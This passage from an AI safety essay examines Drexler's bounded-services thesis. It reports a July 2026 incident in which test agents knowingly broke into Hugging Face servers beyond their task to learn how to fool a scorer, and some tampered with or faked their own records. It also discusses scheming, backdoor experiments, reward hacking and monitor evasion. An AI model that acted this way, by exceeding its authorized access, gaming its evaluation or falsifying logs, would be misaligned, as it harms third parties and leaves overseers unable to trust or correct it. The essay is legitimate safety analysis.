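Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had soon found a shortcut to the flags, but after reading the test's published description, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it as a reason. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model made these classifications, and the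 investigators didn't have time to check them closely.

The attack achieved nothing for the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag. Agents that had the flag days earlier already met the scorer's requirements.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. Their assignment did not cover how training had produced the behavior, so that explanation comes only from OpenAI.

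### A bounded assignment with unbounded effects

What matters for Drexler's critics is that each agent had a bounded assignment to obtain one flag from one program, and nothing that happened after scoring could change the result. The agents' actions still affected another company's servers. Ignorance of what was authorized doesn't explain this, since one agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents refused to take part, but over 90 percent of the 533 active on the board during the attack quickly joined.

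The incident is also hard to reconcile with Drexler's later argument that bounded tasks don't produce convergent instrumental goals such as acquiring resources. Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, 66 gave a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials as a reason for joining. Shah had hoped that a time limit would prevent this, but some of these agents had budgets large enough to run for days. Their behavior doesn't establish that they had an internal objective different from the task, because an incomplete score would be enough to reward it.

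Drexler's defenders can answer that hardly any of his conditions were met. The scorer checked only the flag, so attacking a third party didn't lower an agent's score. Agents also had little reason to limit their use of resources. OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get, and the more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to join the message board. The models were general systems rather than ones specialized for a single task, and their earlier training had rewarded going out of bounds.

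OpenAI also tested the models with the instructions and software its customers use. In these preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. This fits Drexler's view that learned patterns depend on context and are fairly easy to modify. The drop is less reassuring when many agents can share what they find, because one percent of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found the credentials that gave the others their first way in.

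The incident doesn't refute Drexler's conditional claim, because he never said that a bounded task is safe when the objective leaves out its costs. But the claim looks less useful in practice than it did in 2019. The test instructions required agents to use only the specified weakness, but OpenAI's scorer didn't penalize them for breaking that rule. If a leading developer can leave such a gap in a security test, a company that buys a scheduling service will probably leave larger ones.

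The remedy has its own problem, because a penalty based on records that the system can alter gives it a reason to alter them. The agents expected a penalty for getting the flag in the wrong way, and many looked for ways to hide what they had done. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some faked entries, all of them small tests. Models trained with a real penalty might have behaved differently, though they would still have had this incentive if they could alter the records.

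### Setting a price in advance

In the clinic, somebody has noticed that follow-up calls matter, and only the price remains to be set. Suppose the clinic charges the service p points for each hour it takes from the calls:

score = log₂ x − p × (hours taken from calls)

The service then chooses x = 1.44 ÷ p hours of appointments, up to the limit of 10. With p = 0.29, it chooses 5 hours, the best outcome for the clinic. If the clinic halves this price, the service takes all 10 hours, as it would with no price. If the clinic doubles it instead, the service stops at 2.5 hours, where the value is 4.23, still a little better than at the start.

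In this example, setting a price too low is disastrous, while setting it too high wastes an opportunity, which supports Drexler's willingness to charge more than a resource costs. But a price on calls does not protect a good that nobody listed, and the theorem requires only one such omission.

Nobody could list every outside system that an agent might break into. A general rule against unauthorized access would have covered the attack, and applying such a rule takes judgment about each action. Drexler proposed to get that judgment from an AI system that predicts what people would approve of. The July records suggest that this is feasible, since many of the agents recognized in writing that what they were doing was out of scope. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, on some of the records. It would have flagged most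 of the dangerous actions in each one. (OpenAI ran this check after the fact, when it already knew what had gone wrong.)

When a reviewer's approval counts toward the training score, instead of only determining which actions are blocked, optimization favors harmful actions that the reviewer misses. This is the kind of risk that led DeepSeek to avoid neural judges. OpenAI is nevertheless expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders are meant to reward an agent for recognizing that a task is broken and stopping safely. That directly addresses the July case, because under the old scoring an agent with an impossible task earned nothing for giving up.

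### Penalizing impact as such

Low-impact measures are meant to avoid the need to list every cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, which Drexler also cites, to add a large penalty for any difference the system makes to the world. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities of possible states of the world differ from what they would be if the system had never existed.

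In the theorem's model, this idea works if the system can't change any of the uncounted goods, because every gain in a suitably chosen score is then a real gain. But in the clinic example, keeping the calls at 8 hours leaves 2 hours for appointments, which is where the clinic started, so the service could do no harm and no good. It could improve things only if some staff time was being wasted, or if the objective included two goods that the service could trade against each other.

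Impact is hard to measure. Most services are meant to change something, so the measure has to separate wanted effects from unwanted ones, which requires much of the judgment it was supposed to replace. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that robustly restricting a system's impact on a large and unknown set of goods will remain difficult.

Comparing the actual world with one without the system can also understate the system's impact when many systems act together. Suppose a penalty had applied separately to each of the 700 agents in the attack. If any one of them had never existed, the other 699 would probably have carried on, so its measured impact would have been close to zero. The penalty would have to be based on comparing the actual world with one in which none of the agents existed, and then dividing the blame among them. This problem would arise often in Drexler's model because it has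 many services.

Low-impact measures might still help a service with few legitimate effects. An agent in a sealed test should change nothing outside the test, so a measure could penalize any outside effect without weighing good effects against bad. That simple standard wouldn't work for a delivery or scheduling service, which is supposed to have outside effects.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their best result by combining low impact with regular human intervention. At each interval, people look at the current state and choose two goods for the objective, the one that would gain the most value from a little more of the shared resource and the one that would gain the least. The system shifts the resource between those two and leaves everything else alone. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. In the clinic, that means shifting hours from calls to appointments and stopping at 5.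 The method requires people to know which goods matter most at the moment and to keep control of the objective.

The guarantee is weaker when people can revise the objective but the system's side effects aren't restricted. It then holds only if the system doesn't destroy things of value that the objective leaves out for negligible gains, and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. The agents spread through Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on July 19. A monitoring tool had raised an alert about related activity on June 27, but the staff on call had advised that there was no need to stop the test.

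## Whether the internal objective matches the task

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may simply have been pursuing the score that their training rewarded. If so, a better-designed score would have been enough to fix the problem. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a learned optimizer's internal objective could differ from the training objective, a problem that a better-designed score might not fix.

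General-purpose machinery is dangerous in this way only if it serves the wrong objective. A translation system could contain a highly capable general-purpose planner and do no harm, as long as the planner searched only for better translations. Drexler's critics therefore need to explain why a system's internal objective would differ from its task, as well as why the system would learn to search at all.

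### Many goals behind one good score

The usual reason to expect a mismatch is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, gives the general form. If a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and nobody has a strong reason to expect a Y, it will probably draw an X. Here the Ys are the few internal objectives that match what developers want, and the Xs are all the others.

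Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, works out a careful version. It concerns "schemers", AI systems that do well in training as a way of gaining power later. In his example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Four kinds of goal-directed model could earn a high reward:

| What the model ultimately pursues | Why it collects coins in training |
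|---|---|
| Gold coins during the episode | Coins are its goal |
| Something that closely tracks those coins | Pursuing it yields coins as well |
| Reward during the episode | Coins bring reward |
| Almost anything over the long run, such as paperclips or staples | A high reward helps it gain power later |

The first three rows require fairly specific goals, while the last allows an enormous range of them. In this sense, more of the models that score well are schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

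Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of these models. Knowing that a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one doesn't help much in guessing where Bob ate if he prefers Mexican food. Carlsmith also supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like one. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps help only if non-schemers score better or the training method favors them for some other reason.

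He is persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal". The number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters to him somewhat. He wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility that a model does well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal.

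Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a system that is coherently goal-directed, somewhat better than people at its work, aware of its own situation, and trained by standard methods on diverse, long-horizon, real-world tasks. A service with a bounded task is close to the opposite of that, and he thinks training on shorter-horizon tasks might reduce the risk.

### Whether the wrong goal is simpler

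A mismatch could also arise because a proxy takes less of the network to represent than the real target. Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, since so many different goals could lead to scheming, but he thinks the difference is tiny. A capable model already has concepts such as honesty and reward, because it needs them to understand the world. To pursue one of them, it needs only something like a pointer to the concept. Even if the model had 2^50 concepts, an efficient labeling would need at most 50 bits for the average concept. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

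This argument is good for large general models but weaker for the lean services Drexler recommends. A network trained only on mazes has no ready-made concept of a door, so learning to seek red instead could save far more than the few bits needed to point to an existing concept. Broad knowledge may therefore make the right objective easier to learn, but it also makes a wrong one more dangerous.

Nobody has been able to establish that a learned optimizer with aims of its own is always more complex than a system that just does the task, so a preference for simple systems may not exclude it. The optimizer also has to represent its aims and plan for them. But as Demski explains in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a system that predicts people can reuse the machinery it already has for representing goals and planning, so the added complexity may be small. He suggests looking for tasks that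 don't overlap with agency in this way. Theorem proving might qualify, but translation probably doesn't.

### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply to Carlsmith with a parody. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Astronomically many functions give the right answer on all 992 examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers on nearly every other pair. The network generalized to new sums, although by the logic of counting it should have failed on them.

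Other researchers found some bad solutions by rewarding a network for failing on examples outside its training set. The resulting networks got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training in the same experiment reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples, even though bad solutions were nearby.

Belrose and Pope conclude that a count can't be used to predict what training will produce unless one knows how training selects among the possibilities, and they apply this to the hazy version of the counting argument too. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. One reason they give is that networks favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior drastically at a subtle sign that it could get away with something. This preference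 seems too weak to prevent scheming in language models, which already reverse an answer when a user adds the word "not".

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied in the comments that the parody is based on counting functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and outputs, when it should be based on counting the programs that produce them. A short program leaves room for bits that do nothing, and each setting of those bits gives another program with the same behavior.

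Suppose, with invented figures, that a network has 100 bits of memory, the rule for addition takes 20 bits, and a table of memorized sums takes 60. The rule leaves 80 bits spare and the table leaves 40, so 2^80 settings of the memory implement the rule and 2^40 implement the table. The rule is about a trillion times as common, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network will generalize.

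The corrected count no longer automatically favors schemers, because the result depends on which goals have short descriptions. One of the essay's authors objected that this isn't really counting any more, since it assumes from the start that short programs are likelier. The same author added that reasoning about idealized computers may not apply to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that applying such theory to real systems is fraught, and said he would rather turn to experiments. He cited one in which he and his colleagues had trained language models to behave deceptively. Later safety training removed the behavior from small models but not from large ones. A critic answered that planted deception may be much harder or much easier to remove than deception that a model arrives at by reasoning from some other goal, and that the experiment doesn't show which.

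Another commenter pointed out that a network that has memorized its training sums fails on the first new one, whereas a competent schemer would pass every test its developers set, whatever its goal. Ordinary mismatches are more like memorization, in that testing can expose them. One game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem.

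Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible objectives is not, by itself, evidence of a mismatch. But their 0.1 percent estimate for scheming doesn't follow, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. For a bounded service, varied training cases can distinguish between many objectives that would otherwise fit the training equally well, as long as the system isn't already capable of deliberately passing the tests.

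### Misbehavior that spreads from coding tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models that learned to game coding tasks in training also misbehaved on unrelated tests. The effect shrank when the researchers told the models in the training instructions that gaming the tasks was acceptable.

The coding score didn't reward misbehavior elsewhere, yet the misbehavior spread, which is evidence against the idea that training on a bounded task affects only that task. Training may have strengthened a pattern the models had learned from human writing, in which people who cheat at one thing often behave badly in others, so the spread doesn't show that the models had acquired a hidden objective. The effect of the instructions fits this explanation, because permission changes what an act implies about the person who does it. The explanation also fits Drexler's view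 that learned patterns depend on context. But a developer who looked only at the coding scores would have had no warning in either case.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

If a system competently pursued the wrong objective, its failures should all point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models. They gave a fixed model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

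error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. An invented example shows how it works for a service that should estimate a delivery time of 10 minutes:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
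|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure for multiple-choice questions and for programming tasks, where they recorded which tests the code passed. They studied Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions and tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

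Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors. Incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even as both bias and variance fall. For example, if bias² drops from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 20 to 3, but incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.67.

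In an experiment that comes close to deliberately building a learned optimizer, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a hand-written program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This is mildly reassuring about mismatches, but every training example displayed the right objective, with no correlated feature that the networks could have learned to pursue instead.

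They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Objections to the measure

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that its presentation switches between the two. An incoherent agent in ordinary English has no stable aim, whereas the paper uses the term for an agent whose errors vary.

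*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion, and objects to sorting questions by reasoning length. Models reason longer on harder questions, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so difficulty could explain why incoherence rises with reasoning length. Their partial answer is that long attempts at a question were still more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, with little difference in accuracy. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them, so longer reasoning doesn't simply cause incoherence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

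The measure also doesn't show whether a system has an objective. Consistent errors can come from a bad rule of thumb. In the experiment with 100 copies of BERT, every copy failed on the same passive sentences, but this is no reason to think the copies had a goal of misreading them. A system could also pursue one wrong goal by a different route each time and give inconsistent answers.

Bias has two sources, which Hägele and colleagues separate:

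bias = bias from the internal objective + bias from the training objective

The first term is the gap between what the system does on average and what training scored. The second is the gap between what training scored and what the developers wanted. The researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, and worry that it would dominate in capable systems with badly specified objectives. The July attack, in which hundreds of agents joined a common effort, looks more like that case than like a hot mess.

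Developers can also reduce variance without changing bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged a group of answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group. For example, with a bias² of 4 and a variance of 16, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 1, and incoherence drops from 0.8 to 0.2. A translation service that votes among its drafts should therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones will be systematic. Voting is less practical for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

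### What would count as evidence

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's internal objective from what they call its behavioral objective, which is what its behavior appears to optimize. Every system has a behavioral objective, and even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So a goal that summarizes a model's behavior well may not be one the model uses. They also concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

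Behavior is better evidence of a system's objective when the candidate objectives call for different actions. If an agent goes to red objects in many unfamiliar mazes, and finds new routes to them when the old ones are blocked, "reach something red" predicts more of its behavior than a list of habits would. Disagreement between separately trained copies can help find cases where the candidate objectives call for different actions. Demski describes a method that answers only when all the candidate systems in a set agree and otherwise asks for feedback. If at least one of them is accurate and harmless, a harmful one can block an answer but can't control it. He thinks other drawbacks make the method much less appealing. No behavioral test is conclusive for a system that knows it is being tested and has a reason to pass.

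Examining a network's internals avoids that difficulty in principle. The most convincing result would be to find the criterion a network uses to choose among plans, change it, and see the network pursue the new target just as skillfully. Interpretability research has made more progress identifying procedures than objectives. Von Oswald and colleagues recovered a learning procedure from small transformers, and Gao and colleagues traced simple circuits in sparse transformers well enough to predict a mistake. Neither group identified a criterion that a general language model uses to choose among actions.

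Knowing a system's internal objective may not help much in predicting what it does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner with a known objective, in which a language model proposes plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the model proposes a huge number of plans, they expect the winner to be an odd one that fools the classifier, such as a plan to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to be a plan to blackmail the hospital, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical plans and there is no reason it would give blackmail an extreme score.

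### A wrong objective that stays inside the task

The hospital planner would be disastrous for patients, but it wouldn't try to acquire anything. Similarly, a translator that had learned to favor fluency over accuracy might turn "may terminate" into "will terminate" in a contract, but it would do nothing beyond translating. Such objectives are wrong for the task yet stay within its limits, and ordinary quality control has a fair chance of catching them.

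Training on a bounded task puts some pressure on a model to keep its goals within the task's limits. Carlsmith points out that until a model understands its situation, training penalizes long-term goals whenever they lead it to give up reward in the current episode. If a coin-collecting agent with ten moves spends two of them hiding coins for later, it collects less than an agent that cares only about the current episode, so training selects against it. Developers could strengthen this effect by giving the model more opportunities to trade present reward for future gain. But training doesn't penalize a long-term goal that never affects behavior during training, or one held by a model that has worked out that it should wait to pursue it.

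A time limit on a model's objective also doesn't limit the model's effects. Carlsmith warns that a model that pursues only reward within the current episode could still deceive its developers or try to escape their control to get it. The longer the episode, the more the model could achieve this way.

Drexler's fixed starting state helps here in a way that a speed penalty doesn't. Demski observes that a long-running system, such as one that controls traffic, could spread a harmful calculation over enough time to satisfy any limit on its speed. A service that starts every job afresh would have to finish the calculation within one job, unless its developers let it keep information between jobs.
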